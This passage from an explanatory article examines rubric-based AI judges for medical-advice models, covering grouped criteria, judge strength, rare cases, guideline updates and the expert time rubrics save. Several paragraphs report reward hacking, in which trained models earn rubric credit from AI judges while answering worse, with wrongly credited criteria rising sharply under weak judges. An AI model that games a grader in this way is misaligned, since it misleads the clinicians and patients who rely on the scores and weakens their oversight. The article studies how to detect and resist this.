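Grouping the criteria worked better. The researchers gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the pregnancy and same-day care criteria in the nausea example form a group worth 14 points, the draft that omits the pregnancy question scores (4 + 2) / 20 = 30% instead of 60%. In the experiment, this method raised the score on the unused criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge rather than physicians gave the experiment's scores.

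Better judges also help, but only partly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines medical criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied. With a weak training judge, the share of these that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong training judge, it stayed at 15–21%. Even with the strong training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

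In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. It is therefore probably safer for the judge to check each criterion in a group separately and for software to combine the verdicts.

Two other methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. Whichever method a hospital uses, it should keep some physician-written criteria out of training and have physicians read a sample of answers without a rubric.

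A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is better than a physician's. Physicians' answers to 285 of the ClinConsensus cases met only 34% of the criteria on average, as graded by other physicians. AI models met 40–52% on the full set, though an AI judge graded those answers. Physicians may score lower simply because they leave out much of what a 30-item list covers.

### Rare cases and changing guidelines

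No general list covers every danger. In ClinConsensus, about 42% of the criteria apply to only one case. For example, a rubric for appointment messages would probably not mention patients who have stopped taking a blood thinner. The AI judge can look for serious dangers that are not on the list, and software can send an expert the cases that match few principles. Both methods may miss the same unusual case, so random audits are still needed.

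When a guideline changes, the team can quickly find the affected criteria if it has recorded the source of each one. Updating those criteria changes the judge at once, but a model trained on the old criteria will still follow them. The hospital should restore expert review of the affected outputs, add the new rule to the model's instructions, and retrain the model if it keeps making the old recommendation.

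### How many uses repay the cost

A rubric saves expert time only when the judge's score replaces a judgment that an expert would otherwise have made. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is:

uses = expert minutes spent on the rubric / expert minutes saved per use

Suppose an expert judgment takes 90 seconds and experts still audit 10% of the judge's scores. Each use then saves 1.35 minutes on average.

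| What the experts produce | Expert time | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric for one case (assumed time) | 20 minutes | 15 |
| The same, if only half of the rubrics pass testing | 40 minutes | 30 |
| ClinConsensus case and rubric, as reported | 10 to 20 hours | 440 to 890 |
| ClinAlign's labels and rubrics, as reported | 632 hours | 28,000 |
| The same, at 5 minutes per pass | 3,300 hours | 148,000 |

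A rubric for one case can score only new answers to that case, so it is mainly useful for comparing versions of a system. Shah and colleagues generated 70 notes per case across seven versions, which would easily justify 20 or 40 minutes of work on a rubric, but not 10 hours.

General principles can apply to every message. If a hospital would otherwise have experts rate all 400 of its daily drafts, a project like ClinAlign would save as much expert time as it took within 70 days, based on the reported hours, or within about a year, assuming 5 minutes per pass. Ten hours of upkeep a month would take about 440 more uses to offset, little more than one day's drafts.

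If a clinician must still approve every draft before it goes out, the judge's scores don't reduce the time spent on approval. Not every score given during training replaces a physician's review either. The main training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* each scored up to 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 answers, far more than anyone would have asked physicians to read.
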